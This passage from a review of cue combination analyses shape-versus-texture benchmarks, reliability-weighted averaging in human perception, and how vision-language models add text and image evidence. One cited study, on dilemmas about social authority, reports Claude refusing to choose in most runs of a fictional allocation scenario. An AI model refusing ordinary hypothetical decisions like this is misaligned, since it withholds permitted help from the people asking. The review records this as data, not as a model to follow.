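Kim and colleagues found that people correctly named 78% of the shapes in the original conflict images, but only 42% of the textures. Each image contained both cues, so the competing cue may have affected these figures, but they suggest that the images favour shape for people. The networks named the texture more often than the shape. This could happen because they have a texture bias or because they find these shapes harder to recognise, and a win share can't distinguish between the two explanations.

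Kim and colleagues' own image set, REFINED-BIAS, shows one cue at a time. Its shape pictures are white contours on black. To make them, the researchers isolated an object, blurred its interior and traced the remaining edges. For the texture pictures, they cut patches from inside an object and rearranged them, which removed the outline and the larger internal structure. The shapes come from ten categories, such as hourglasses, and the textures from ten others, such as strawberries and cheetahs. People named 99% of the shapes and 87% of the textures correctly.

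The score uses the position of the correct category in the network's full ranking of possible answers:

sensitivity = average of (1 / rank of the correct category).

A correct category in first place contributes 1, in second place 0.5 and in hundredth place 0.01. Averaging over the shape pictures gives shape sensitivity, and averaging over the texture pictures gives texture sensitivity. Shape preference is then

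shape sensitivity / (shape sensitivity + texture sensitivity).

This ratio has the same weakness as the original score, because sensitivities of 0.08 and 0.02 give the same shape preference as 0.80 and 0.20. Reporting the two sensitivities separately is the improvement, because it lets readers see whether a network recognises either cue.

The separate figures change the picture considerably. Kim and colleagues compared ResNet-50s that had learned from ImageNet in different ways. *Adversarial training* adds small pixel changes to the training images, chosen to make the network fail, so that it learns to resist them. Another group of methods blends pairs of photographs or masks parts of them. The table shows one network of each kind, with the original shape-bias score calculated over the benchmark's own categories:

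| ResNet-50 training | Shape sensitivity | Texture sensitivity | Shape preference (REFINED-BIAS) | Original shape-bias score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.56 | 0.57 | 50% | 22% |
| Blended and masked photographs | 0.85 | 0.68 | 56% | 20% |
| Adversarial, with large pixel changes | 0.43 | 0.50 | 46% | 74% |

The network in the second row became better at recognising both cues, especially shape, but its original score fell slightly. The adversarially trained network became worse at recognising both cues, but its original score more than tripled. Someone who had only the original scores would conclude that the wrong network had become better at recognising shape.

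Kim and colleagues conclude that the original benchmark gives a false result for adversarial training, which they didn't expect to change shape preference. But the original benchmark and REFINED-BIAS measure different things, and a network may recognise shapes less well on their own yet follow them more often when they conflict with texture. For example, adversarial training might teach a network to ignore fine patterns, which would weaken the painted texture in the conflict images more than the clean patches in REFINED-BIAS. To test this, an experimenter would need to vary the strength of both cues in the same image.

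The researchers also tested *quantisation*, which stores a network's numbers with fewer bits. As they reduced several ResNets from 32 bits to 2, shape preference on the original benchmark rose although ImageNet accuracy fell. In REFINED-BIAS, both sensitivities and shape preference fell. A network's shape-bias score may therefore rise while the network gets worse at recognising shapes. This would happen if quantisation reduced texture answers proportionally more than shape answers.

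The two benchmarks also give conflicting results on whether models with a stronger shape preference are better at recognition. On the original images, ResNet-50s with a stronger texture preference tended to be more accurate when only the training method varied, but when the architecture varied instead, models with a stronger shape preference tended to be more accurate. With REFINED-BIAS, shape preference was associated with higher accuracy in both comparisons.

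Kim and colleagues judge their benchmark, REFINED-BIAS, partly by whether it gives the results they expected. They expected four kinds of training to increase shape preference and adversarial training to leave it unchanged, and its results matched all five expectations. This supports the benchmark only as far as the expectations are right. The results also depended on the choice of categories. On categories without an especially distinctive shape or texture, none of the four expected increases was statistically significant, while adversarial training produced a significant difference.

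The standard ResNet-50's nearly equal sensitivities fit with the findings of Burgert and colleagues, who suppressed one cue at a time and concluded that such networks have no inherent texture bias. They found that these networks depend mainly on local shape, though this varied by image type. Models for ordinary photographs depended most on shape, models for medical images on colour, and models for satellite and aerial images on texture. Neither study contradicts the finding that texture usually wins on the original conflict images, because neither made the cues compete.

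REFINED-BIAS also has only one version of each cue. It doesn't make the contours fainter or the textures weaker in steps, and it never combines the two in one picture. It can therefore show how well a network recognises each cue as drawn, but it can't show a response curve or the mix at which the network would start to favour shape over texture.

### When a fixed set is good enough

A fixed set gives every model the same images, so research groups can compare results directly. It also takes less compute. A model needs 1,200 passes for the original conflict images, but 43,200 if the experimenter renders each image at six strengths of shape and six of texture. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* still recommends the shape-bias score for comparing models, despite the effect of background texture, but not as the only evidence of how well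 a model represents shape.

Comparisons between observers are reliable if their response curves don't cross within the range of mixes that matters. One set of images can't show whether the curves cross, but a large gap makes a reversal less likely. People's 96% and ResNet-50's 22% are about 4.4 log-odds units apart, so to reverse the ranking, a different mix would have to raise ResNet-50's log-odds by over 4.4 units more than people's. For M and N at m = 0.5, a relative change of 0.7 units would be enough to reverse it. The label "texture-biased" is less secure than the ranking, since a change of about 1.3 units would bring ResNet-50 to an even split.

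Comparing the same model before and after training can also mislead, because training may change the slope of its curve. Suppose that training makes N's curve as steep as M's but leaves its balance point at 0.35. N's share of shape answers then rises from 71% to 97% on images at m = 0.8 and falls from 43% to 23% on images at m = 0.2. A research group that used only the first set of images could report that training increased shape bias, and a group that used only the second could report that training reduced it, although N's balance point has not changed.

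A fixed set is also appropriate when its mix resembles the inputs a model will receive in use. For example, an insurer may want to know whether a model will follow a scanned invoice or the typed summary when they disagree. The insurer can measure the win share on a representative sample of its own documents, and does not need to know which source would win at equal strength. The result holds only while the documents stay similar. In Barua and colleagues' tests on documents, a 2-pixel blur was enough to move Qwen3.5 from the image's answer to the text's, so a worse scanner could reverse the result.

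With a response curve, the insurer could measure the strengths of the new documents and average the curve over them to estimate the new win share without repeating the whole test. For model M, the predicted share rises from 27% to 73% when the proportion of items at m = 0.8 rises from 20% to 80%. The insurer could not predict the size of this change from the original 27% alone.

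## How two cues of given strength combine into one choice

A response curve shows which cue an observer follows at each mix of cue strengths, but different rules for combining the cues can produce nearly the same curve. For example, an observer that follows the stronger cue and one that adds the evidence from both can have the same balance point. Knowing the rule helps researchers predict choices at untested mixes.

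### Four candidate rules

Take the cat's outline filled with elephant skin again. The experimenter shows each cue alone and measures the log-odds of "cat" over "elephant". Let x be the log-odds from the outline, which is normally positive, and y the log-odds from the skin, which is normally negative. If the observer leans towards neither answer beforehand, four simple rules for the joint log-odds are:

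- *The stronger cue takes all*: x or y, whichever is further from zero.
- *Weighted averaging*: w·x + (1 − w)·y, with w between 0 and 1.
- *Addition*: x + y, or a version in which each cue has its own weight.
- *Addition with an interaction*: x + y + k·x·y, so that the effect of one cue depends on the strength of the other.

With w = 0.5 and k = −0.2, the rules give these joint log-odds:

| Outline alone | Skin alone | Stronger takes all | Averaging | Addition | With interaction |
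|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +3 | −1 | +3 | +1 | +2 | +2.6 |
| +1 | −3 | −3 | −1 | −2 | −1.4 |
| +1 | −1 | tie | 0 | 0 | +0.2 |
| +3 | −3 | tie | 0 | 0 | +1.8 |
| +3 | +3 | +3 | +3 | +6 | +4.2 |

If the stronger cue alone decides the choice, changing the weaker cue has no effect until it overtakes the other, and then the log-odds jump from favoring one category to favoring the other. Under averaging and addition, the log-odds change smoothly. In this table, the averages are always half the sums, so both rules give even odds at the same mixes. Averaging is a special case of weighted addition in which the weights sum to 1. In the last row, where cat fur replaces the skin, an observer who averages is no surer of "cat" with two good cues than with one, while an observer who adds is much surer.

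The first three rules all balance when the two cues are equally strong, so titration can't distinguish them. The interaction bends the line of balance points. An outline of about 0.8 balances a skin of −1, and one of about 1.9 balances a skin of −3. An experimenter would have to titrate at several strengths of skin to notice the bend.

### Why reliable cues should count for more

Researchers first tested averaging in tasks where the answer is a quantity, such as a size or a position. Suppose that a person looks at a block and feels it, and gets an estimate V of its height from vision and an estimate T from touch. Both are right on average, and their errors are independent, with standard deviations σV and σT. The combined estimate is

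w·V + (1 − w)·T,

and its variance is

w²·σV² + (1 − w)²·σT².

To find the weight that makes this variance smallest, we set its derivative with respect to w to zero, which gives w·σV² = (1 − w)·σT², and so

w = (1/σV²) / (1/σV² + 1/σT²).

Each cue's weight is proportional to its reliability, which is 1 divided by its variance. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1 for vision and 2 for touch, the reliabilities are 1 and 0.25, and vision's weight is 1/1.25 = 0.8. If the experimenter blurs vision until its standard deviation is 4, its reliability falls to 0.0625 and its weight to 0.2. A block that looks 56 mm high and feels 52 mm high should seem 55.2 mm high with clear vision and 52.8 mm high with blurred vision.

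The derivation also predicts how precise the combined estimate will be, because the reliabilities add:

1/σ² = 1/σV² + 1/σT².

In the example, the combined noise is about 0.89 with clear vision and 1.79 with blurred vision, slightly less than the better cue's noise in each case. The reduction is largest when the cues are equally noisy. This second prediction distinguishes an observer who blends the cues from one who switches between them.

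Hillis, Watt and colleagues (2004) note in *Slant from texture and disparity cues* that, if the errors follow a bell curve, no other rule gives a more precise unbiased estimate. They also derive the rule from Bayes' theorem. In that version, the observer's prior expectation gets its own weight, like a third cue, but this weight is negligible when the expectation is vague.

### Tests on people

Psychologists at first thought that when two senses conflict, one of them, usually vision, dominates the other. Barua and colleagues recount later experiments in which touch could dominate instead when vision was degraded. Reliability weighting explains both results and predicts the weight each sense gets at every level of degradation.

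Marc Ernst and Martin Banks tested this prediction in *Humans integrate visual and haptic information in a statistically optimal fashion* (2002). People saw virtual ridges about 55 mm high, felt them between finger and thumb through a pair of force-feedback devices, and judged which of two was taller. The researchers made vision less reliable by adding noise to the depth of the dots that formed the picture.

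Ernst and Banks first measured each sense alone. People could just detect a height difference of about 8.5% by touch. By vision, the threshold was about 4% without visual noise and 20% with the most noise. Thresholds are proportional to the underlying noise in each sense, so the predicted weight for vision is about 0.82 without visual noise and 0.15 with the most. They then made the seen and felt heights of one ridge differ slightly and measured the balance point. As visual noise increased, people's judgments moved from the seen height towards the felt height, and the shift was close to the predicted one. Their precision when using both senses was also close to the prediction.

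David Alais and David Burr applied the same reasoning to ventriloquism, in which a voice seems to come from the dummy's moving mouth. In *The ventriloquist effect results from near-optimal bimodal integration* (2004), people judged the position of a brief blob of light paired with a click. The blob was 4, 32 or 64 degrees wide, and wider blobs are harder to locate. With the narrowest blob, people located the pair near the light, as in ordinary ventriloquism. With the widest, they located it near the click, and with the middle one, between the two. Neither sense dominated at every width, which a test with only narrow blobs would not have shown.

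Hillis and colleagues varied the reliability of their cues by changing the viewing conditions, without adding noise. Four observers judged the slant of a surface from its texture, which looks more compressed the more the surface slants away, and from binocular disparity, the difference between the two eyes' views. The reliability of texture increases with slant but doesn't change with distance, while disparity becomes less reliable with distance. The observers viewed surfaces at 19.1, 57.3 and 171.9 cm. As the theory predicts, they gave disparity less weight as the distance and slant increased, and they were more precise with both cues than with either alone. The researchers report a few discrepancies from the predictions.

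The predictions depend on measuring each cue accurately on its own, which the researchers took unusual care to do. To isolate disparity, they replaced the texture with 64 scattered dots. With one eye closed, observers could detect only very large changes in slant, at least ten times the threshold with both eyes, so the dots gave almost no information besides disparity. But the dots still formed a faint texture that indicated an unslanted surface, and one observer may have given it some weight. This is a mild case of the problem Scarfe describes, in which a constant conflicting cue distorts a measurement meant to isolate a single cue.

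The visual system also has to adjust disparity for distance to estimate slant from it. If observers had compared the two surfaces' raw disparities instead of their slants, the single-cue test would have missed any errors in this adjustment and made disparity seem more reliable than it is. The researchers checked this by showing the two surfaces at different distances, and found that most observers took distance into account.

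The weights can also change from one trial to the next. In an experiment by ter Horst, Koppen and colleagues (2015), in *Reliability-Based Weighting of Visual and Vestibular Cues in Displacement Estimation*, six people sat on a motorised sled in front of a cloud of simulated stars. They felt one movement and saw another, with a difference of 5 cm, and judged which of two movements was longer. The researchers made vision less reliable by moving some of the stars to random positions, and mixed three levels of this noise at random. They calculated the weight of vision from the balance point:

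weight of vision = (balance point − felt distance) / (seen distance − felt distance).

For example, if a person saw 22.5 cm, felt 17.5 cm and had a balance point of 21.5 cm, the visual weight would be 0.8. The measured weights rose and fell with visual reliability, even though participants could not know which level came next. Using both cues improved precision at the two higher levels of visual reliability but not at the lowest, where theory predicts little gain. The measured thresholds did not differ significantly from the predicted ones, but with only six participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

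Not every experiment supports exact reliability weighting. Barua and colleagues cite a 2003 study by Battaglia, Jacobs and Aslin in which people relied on vision more than its reliability justified. They also cite later work in which listeners differed in how they weighted sound and sight in speech. Researchers described these departures by adding a bias to the model. Averaging also fails when the two estimates are too far apart.

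### Adding evidence for a choice between two answers

A block that looks 56 mm high and feels 52 mm high can seem 55 mm high, but a picture with a cat's outline and an elephant's skin has no sensible average. For a choice between two answers, Bayes' theorem leads to addition. Let t and v be a text and an image that support different answers, A for the text and B for the image. The theorem gives

P(A | t, v) / P(B | t, v) = [P(t, v | A) / P(t, v | B)] × [P(A) / P(B)].

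Now assume that the cues are *conditionally independent*, meaning that once we know the right answer, the text tells us nothing more about what the image will look like. Then P(t, v | A) = P(t | A) × P(v | A), and similarly for B. After taking logarithms, we get

joint log-odds = text evidence + image evidence + prior.

The text evidence is ln[P(t | A) / P(t | B)], the image evidence is ln[P(v | A) / P(v | B)], and the prior is the log-odds before either cue appears. If we ask the question with the text alone, we get the text evidence plus the prior, and the image alone likewise gives the image evidence plus the prior. Adding these two measurements would count the prior twice, so

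joint log-odds = log-odds with text + log-odds with image − prior.

Suppose a model's log-odds for the text's answer are −0.5 with only the question, +3 with the text and −2 with the image. The text evidence is then +3.5, the image evidence is −1.5, and the predicted joint log-odds are +1.5.

Reliability weighting and the addition of log-odds are closely related. Suppose that a person must decide whether a block is 50 or 60 mm high, and that an estimate of V has bell-curve noise. The evidence for 60 mm is

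10 × (V − 55) / σV².

Dividing by the variance makes a noisy estimate provide little evidence. If we add the same expression for touch, the total is positive exactly when the reliability-weighted average exceeds 55 mm, so the two rules produce the same choice. But the weight in the averaging formula has to change whenever the noise changes, while the weights in the log-odds formula can stay fixed because blur reduces the evidence itself. A log-odds weight other than 1 then means that the observer counts a cue for more or less in combination than alone.

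### A test on vision-language models

Barua and colleagues used this model to predict choices when both cues are degraded. Their 2,765 items consist of 1,000 questions about scanned documents, 1,000 about photographs and 765 about real-world scenes. They resized all the images to about the same number of pixels, then blurred them with radii of 0, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 pixels. In the passage, they replaced 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of the words. Combining every level of blur with every level of word replacement gave a 6 × 6 grid for each item.

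The researchers tested Qwen2.5-VL-3B, Qwen3.5-4B, Gemma3-4B and GLM-4.6V-Flash. They gave each model the question alone, with the text, with the image, and with both. In each case, they measured the average log-probability per token of each of the two answers and took the difference as the log-odds. They then fitted

joint log-odds = βT × text evidence + βV × image evidence + prior,

where βT and βV are the weights of text and image. They estimated a separate pair of weights for each model on each dataset.

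They fitted these weights on the 11 mixes along two edges of the grid, where at least one cue was clean, and tested them with different items on the 25 interior mixes, where both cues were degraded. Only one cue varies along each edge, so if the effects of the two cues did not add, this would show up in the interior.

The researchers compared five rules by R², the share of the variation in the joint log-odds that each rule predicted, averaged over the three datasets:

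| Rule | Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen3.5 | Gemma3 | GLM-4.6V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the more confident cue | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.59 |
| Add, with both weights fixed at 1 | 0.72 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| Add, with two fitted weights | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| Add, with fitted weights and an interaction | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| Add, with a fitted prior weight and a constant | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.87 |

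Adding the two cues with fitted weights predicts the choices much better than following only the more confident cue, so the weaker cue still influences the answer. The weights are also necessary, since fixing both at 1 lowers R² by 0.14 to 0.32. As Scarfe warned, R² can be high even when all the predictions are wrong by the same amount, but the researchers also measured how far the predicted probabilities were from the observed ones. On this measure, the weighted sum's error was between about a quarter and just over a third of the more-confident-cue rule's error for three of the models, and a little over two fifths for Gemma3.

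The interaction improved R² by at most 0.001. This result alone isn't conclusive, because the edge mixes provide limited information about an interaction. But when the researchers repeated the fit with all 36 mixes, still testing on new items, the interaction again added no more than 0.001. A random forest, a flexible method that can detect many kinds of curve and interaction, improved R² by at most 0.015. Addition therefore seems to describe these models well, though it leaves about 30% of the variation in Gemma3's log-odds unexplained.

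Barua and colleagues also found that the weights carried over to other ways of degrading the cues. They blacked out a growing share of the image's pixels and had a language model rewrite each passage in steps that gave weaker and weaker support. In one item, a skier's "Rossignol" brand name went from clearly visible to faintly visible, then became "well-known French winter sports gear", and finally disappeared. They measured the evidence again but kept the old weights, which predicted the new choices almost as well as newly fitted ones, with R² at most 0.021 lower.

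Three larger models, with 7 to 12 billion parameters, gave similar results. Across all seven models and three datasets, refitting on the new degradations changed the ratio of the text weight to the image weight by a median of 4.5%, and always by less than 10%. The ratio is therefore not specific to blur and word replacement. But the test used the same datasets, so it doesn't show that weights fitted on photographs would work on documents. Qwen2.5-VL-3B's ratio was 1.06 on documents and 1.45 on photographs.

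### Following the text while weighting the image more

The decomposition explains how Qwen3.5-4B can give more weight to images and still tend to follow the text. The table gives its average evidence on clean inputs, its fitted weights and the log-odds that they predict. Positive values favour the text's answer:

| Qwen3.5-4B | Documents | Photographs | Scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text evidence | +4.36 | +6.13 | +4.77 |
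| Text weight | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| Image evidence | −3.03 | −3.01 | −1.65 |
| Image weight | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Prior | +0.17 | −0.15 | −0.10 |
| Predicted joint log-odds | +0.05 | +0.18 | +1.00 |

On scenes, the text contributes 4.77 × 0.48, or about 2.3, and the image 1.65 × 0.71, or about 1.2, so the text wins. On documents, the two contributions almost cancel. The predicted average very slightly favours the text, but the model leaned towards the image, so these averages are unreliable when the cues are nearly tied.

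GLM-4.6V-Flash also gave images more weight than text on every dataset. Gemma3-4B followed the text more often than either of these models, yet weighted the two sources almost equally. In *Words or Vision*, Deng, Cao and colleagues (2025) described models as having "blind faith in text". Barua and colleagues argue that such results largely reflect stronger evidence in the text.

The absolute size of the weights is harder to interpret. For the four main models, the two weights sum to between 1.2 and 1.6, where a sum of 1 would be averaging and a sum of 2 would be full addition. This could mean that each cue loses influence when the other is present, but random error in the single-cue measurements also pulls fitted weights towards zero. When the researchers fitted the weights to averages over items instead, Gemma3's weights on photographs rose from 0.70 and 0.67 to 1.06 and 1.03, which is close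 to full addition. Qwen3.5's preference for image evidence remained in this analysis, but some of the smaller preferences for text did not. On scenes, for example, Gemma3's ratio of text weight to image weight fell from 1.27 to 0.95.

The measured evidence also depends partly on how the model phrases its answers. Gemma3 might give "No" a high probability but "no" almost none, so the researchers made it continue from "The answer is". In a check on 90 items, this raised the median combined probability of the two candidate answers, measured at the first token where they differ, from about 3 × 10⁻⁸ to 0.6. Without this step, the measured evidence could partly have reflected capitalisation instead of Gemma3's preference between the answers.

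The log-odds also don't always match the answer a model gives after reasoning. Barua and colleagues asked the models to reason and then choose between the two answers, presented as labelled options, and repeated each question with the labels swapped. They dropped the 20% to 25% of pairs in which swapping the labels changed the answer. The choice agreed with the sign of the log-odds in 75% to 82% of the remaining pairs. Agreement was higher when the log-odds were far from zero, so the measure is least dependable near the balance point.

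The prior had less influence on Qwen3.5 than Bayes' theorem requires, with a fitted weight of 0.53 to 0.66 instead of 1. The experiment didn't vary the prior separately, so it can't show what happens when a passage contradicts a strong prior. The theory also doesn't explain why the models have these weights.

### Accurate models that combine cues badly

A model may be very accurate with one cue and still combine two cues poorly. Ma, Wang and Fountas (2025) introduced BayesBench, a set of estimation tasks, in *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs*. In three of the tasks, models are given text, an image or both, and estimate the position of a marker on a line, the ratio of two lines' lengths, or the straight-line distance between the ends of a winding path. The text and the image describe the same thing, so the cues don't conflict, though they differ in reliability.

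The researchers tested nine models and compared each model's error when it had both inputs with the error it would have had if it combined its two separate estimates optimally. GPT-5 Mini was among the most accurate models overall but combined the inputs inefficiently. On the path task, its error was 0.01 with text and 0.2 with images, on a scale where always guessing the middle of the range gives 1. If we treat these errors as noise, the text is 20 times as precise, and the image should get a weight of

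1 / (1 + 20²) = 0.0025, or about 0.25%.

GPT-5 Mini should have effectively ignored the image. Its answers with both inputs still moved towards the image's estimate, so adding the image made it less accurate. A benchmark that scored only accuracy would have ranked it highly without revealing this. Its near-perfect score with text may be partly due to reasoning, which the researchers could reduce but not switch off.

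Ma and colleagues also tested whether the models changed their behaviour in the right direction when conditions changed, for instance by relying more on prior expectations when an image was blurred. GPT-5 Mini scored highest, but the test measures only the direction of each change, so a model can score well and still use the wrong weights.

Llama-4 Maverick, by contrast, had a lower error than the optimal weighted average. This is possible because that average is optimal only among linear combinations of two finished estimates, and a model that receives the text and image together can compare their details before it forms an estimate. A random forest predicted Llama's combined answers from its separate ones better than any weighted average did, which suggests that Llama did not combine the cues linearly.

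### Errors where the cues cancel

Comparing 110 cm with 1.2 m also requires an observer to combine two cues. The first quantity has the larger number, but the second has the larger unit. The correct answer depends on the sum of two differences, here in base-10 logarithms:

margin = log(110 / 1.2) + log(0.01 / 1) = 1.96 − 2 = −0.04.

The margin is negative, so 1.2 m is larger. Adding the two cues with equal weights is the mathematically correct rule here, so the task is a good test of how accurately a model adds. In *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026) gave seven language models such comparisons, using lengths and masses in metric and imperial units.

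Accuracy was high when the margin was large and fell sharply as the margin approached zero. For Qwen3-4B-Base, the researchers made a grid of number differences and unit differences, with 200 comparisons in each cell. Errors were concentrated along the diagonal where the two cues cancelled. A model that adds the cues correctly but with some noise would also make most of its errors there, so this pattern alone doesn't show that the model uses the wrong rule.

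To find the rule, the researchers predicted how strongly the model preferred one quantity over the other, first from the exact margin and then from other cues. The table gives the R² for metric lengths. In the near ties, the larger quantity is at most about 1.6 times the smaller:

| Information used for the prediction | All comparisons | Near ties |
|---|---|---|
| Exact margin | 0.69 | 0.02 |
| Sizes of the number and unit differences | 0.71 | 0.06 |
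| Only which number and which unit is larger | 0.82 | 0.76 |

The margin hardly varies among near ties, so its low score there isn't surprising. The second row is more informative, because the number and unit differences can each be large even when they cancel. Their exact sizes still predicted very little, while their directions alone predicted most of the model's preference. The model seems to rely mostly on which number and which unit are larger, and too little on how much larger they are. When Sasaki and colleagues changed the parts of the model's internal activity that represented the two differences, its answers shifted accordingly, which suggests that the model uses them.

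These results are consistent with addition, since the third row is a weighted sum of two cues. But a number 100 times as large seems to count for little more than a number twice as large. Adding the doses, here the logarithms of the numbers and units, would give poor predictions near the balance point. Barua and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring the evidence that each dose gave the model.

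### A case against fixed weights

Lee (2026), in *The Authority Expectancy Effect in Multi-Party Conflict*, reports a case in which addition fails. The study asks whether signs of social authority add a fixed weight to one side of a decision. In one scenario, a disaster has left a single sleeping bag for two injured people, one with a stiff hand and the other with ringing in the ear. The first cue is a pair of job titles, which make the person with the stiff hand a surgeon and the other a nurse. The second is a medical report for the person with the stiff hand. Lee tested all four combinations on six models, with 200 runs each. Each cell shows how often the model gave the bag to the hand patient, gave it to the ear patient, or refused to choose:

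| Cues present | Llama 3.3 70B | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 198 / 2 / 0 | 161 / 0 / 39 |
| Job titles | 33 / 167 / 0 | 197 / 3 / 0 |
| Medical report | 200 / 0 / 0 | 2 / 4 / 194 |
| Both | 2 / 198 / 0 | 139 / 17 / 44 |

With the job titles present, the report lowered Llama's log-odds of choosing the hand patient, who held the report, by about 3. If the effects of the report and the titles were additive, the report would have caused the same shift without the titles, reducing choices of the hand patient from 198 of 200 runs to about 167. Instead, it made little difference, and the model chose the hand patient in all 200 runs. The exact size of the interaction is uncertain because the counts are so close to 0 and 200, as Lee acknowledges, but the departure from addition is clear.

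Claude's interaction was also statistically significant, in the opposite direction, but it came mainly from refusals, which Lee counted as failures to choose the hand patient. With only the medical report, Claude refused in 194 runs and chose a patient in six, so the data can't show how the report alone affected its choice between the patients. Leaving out refusals reverses the sign of the estimated interaction. The result therefore shows that the cues interact in determining whether Claude answers, which is a separate question from which cue it follows. Of the other four models, three gave results consistent with addition. The fourth, Gemini, chose the hand patient in every run, so Lee couldn't fit the statistical model to its results.

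In another scenario, a student and a professor each claim that the other struck first, and one of them has a medical report. GPT-5.6 Terra usually directed protective advice only to the student when the student had the report, but almost always to both when the professor had it. Lee treats this as further evidence against fixed weights, but adding fixed weights could produce the same pattern if the report and the student's lower status both count in favour of protection. The two cues would then favour the same person in the first case and different people in the second, where they may roughly cancel.

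The study has other limits. Lee, the only author, coded every response by hand, with an automated check. The cues were either present or absent, so the results can't show whether the interaction would grow gradually with a more senior title or a more detailed report.

If the cues' effects don't add, that is easier to explain in Lee's task than it would have been in Barua and colleagues' experiment. The derivation assumes that each cue means the same thing whether or not the other is present. Barua and colleagues' cues, a passage that names one brand of skis and a photograph that shows another, nearly meet this assumption. In Lee's task, however, a job title can change what an injury means, since a stiff hand threatens a surgeon's work more than most people's. The title may also change how a model interprets a report of that injury. Even an ideal Bayesian observer would then need an interaction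 term.

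## How far apart the cues are, as distinct from how strong they are

The *discrepancy* between two cues is how far apart the answers they indicate are. For example, one cue might be a language model's memory that a drug's maximum daily dose is 20 mg, and the other a leaflet for that drug. If one version of the leaflet gives 45 mg and another gives 300 mg, both in equally clear print, the model can read either figure, but the second is much further from its own answer.

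Strength and discrepancy can change independently. For example, smudging the print weakens the leaflet without changing the figure on it. If an experimenter changes both at once, say from a smudged 45 mg to a clear 300 mg, the response curve mixes two effects. The clearer print should make the model follow the leaflet more often, and the more absurd figure should make it do so less often. These effects could cancel, and the experimenter might wrongly conclude from the flat curve that the print made no difference.

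The discrepancy between two cues is easy to express when the answers they support are doses, dates or positions, but harder when the answers are categories. A cat's outline filled with bear fur is presumably less discrepant than one filled with clocks, but there is no agreed unit for the difference.

In reliability weighting, the weights don't depend on how far apart the cues are. If vision has a weight of 0.8, a block that looks 80 mm high and feels 52 mm high should seem 74.4 mm high, even though a gap that large more likely means the person is looking at one object and holding another.

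### Slant judgments with large conflicts

Knill (2007), in *Robust cue integration*, measured how a cue's weight changes with the discrepancy between cues. Participants judged the slant of a flat disc. A slanted circle casts an elliptical image on the eye, and people tend to interpret an elliptical image as a slanted circle. If the disc is itself an ellipse, its outline therefore indicates the wrong slant, while the difference between the two eyes' views (the stereo cue) indicates the right one.

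Sixteen students adjusted a line until it seemed to stick straight out of the disc. The stereo slant was 35 degrees for eight of them and 55 degrees for the other eight. By stretching or squashing the disc, Knill created conflicts of about 4 to 25 degrees in both directions, and calculated

weight of outline = (judged slant − stereo slant) / (outline slant − stereo slant).

The weight was highest for nearly circular discs and fell smoothly as the conflict grew. It kept falling when the outline indicated less slant than the stereo cue, but levelled off above zero when the outline indicated more.

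Squashing a disc also changes how precisely its outline indicates slant, so this series varied strength together with discrepancy. To separate them, Knill compared two discs that cast almost the same shape on the eye:

| | First disc | Second disc |
|---|---|---|
| Height of image divided by width | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Stereo slant | 35° | 55° |
| Conflict | 25.6° | 3.9° |
| Weight of outline | 0.15 | 0.41 |

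The stereo cue is more reliable at 55 degrees, so reliability alone would predict a lower weight for the second outline. Its weight was higher, which suggests that the smaller discrepancy raised it. Different people judged the two discs, but the gap between the weights is about four times its standard error. The first outline still moved judgments further, by 3.8 degrees (0.15 × 25.6) compared with 1.6 (0.41 × 3.9), because its conflict with the stereo cue was much larger.

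Girshick and Banks (2009), in *Probabilistic combination of slant information*, put stereo and texture-gradient cues to a surface's slant in conflict. People averaged the two cues when the conflict was small but switched to using only one when it was large. They sometimes rejected texture and sometimes stereo, and the rejected cue wasn't necessarily the more variable one. They also had no conscious access to the slants that the separate cues indicated.

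*Proscription supports robust perceptual integration by suppression in human visual cortex* (Rideaux and Welchman, 2018) describes the same data somewhat differently, with judgments first moving away from the more reliable cue as the conflict grows, then returning to it. This is hard to reconcile with Girshick and Banks' summary, unless it describes only an average. In Rideaux and Welchman's own experiment, texture was about twice as reliable as stereo. When the two conflicted, people distinguished slants better than with stereo alone but less well than with texture alone, so the less reliable cue still interfered.

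### Why the two results might differ

Knill averaged the judgments over trials and people, which can turn abrupt switches into a smooth decline. If people followed only the outline on 15% of trials and only the stereo cue on the rest, the outline's average weight would also be 0.15. Knill argues that if people had rejected the outline, its weight would have fallen to zero. But this assumes they always reject the same cue, and Girshick and Banks found that they don't. Differences between people are a less likely explanation, because the eight people's weights were close together (standard error 0.025). The spread of each person's settings could show whether they switched between trials.

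The size of the conflict is unlikely to be the whole explanation. In *Perceptual Incongruence Influences Bistability and Cortical Activation*, people typically saw a single intermediate slant when perspective and stereo cues differed by 20 or even 40 degrees.

A third possibility is that the cues carried different assumptions. Both studies explain their results by the shape of a cue's *likelihood*, which gives the probability of the sensory measurement at each possible slant. If the likelihood is a bell curve, the cue's pull on the estimate grows in proportion to its distance:

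pull = distance / variance.

Two such cues always balance at the same fraction of the way between them, however far apart they are. A *heavy-tailed* likelihood allows for occasional large errors. Suppose that a cue usually has bell-curve noise but could, in rare cases, indicate anything at all. Then

pull = (distance / variance) × probability that this is a usual case.

That probability shrinks as the distance grows, and eventually it shrinks faster than the distance increases, so the pull fades.

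In Knill's model, the usual case is a circle and the rare case is an ellipse of random proportions. The fitted share of random ellipses was 12% in the 35-degree experiment and 4% in the 55-degree one. Knill assumes that nearly circular ellipses are the most common among these. The outline therefore still has a weak influence after the observer has ruled out a circle, and its weight levels off above zero. The good fit is only modest support for the model, because Knill fitted four parameters to ten average weights in each experiment.

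Only the outline has heavy tails in this model, so only it can lose influence. If both cues have heavy tails, an observer may reject either one. A cue can have heavy tails whether or not it is normally noisy, which could explain why Girshick and Banks' observers didn't always reject the noisier cue.

Observers could also reach different judgments from the same probabilities. Knill points out that an observer who wants to minimize squared error should average over the possible kinds of object, which changes the weights gradually. An observer who cares more about identifying the right kind of object would commit to one kind, and would then appear to reject a cue outright.

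### One source or two

Körding, Beierholm and colleagues (2007), in *Causal Inference in Multisensory Perception*, explain the effect of discrepancy by asking whether the two cues come from the same thing. Their model of an observer who sees a light and hears a sound works as follows:

1. The observer receives a noisy position for the light and another for the sound.
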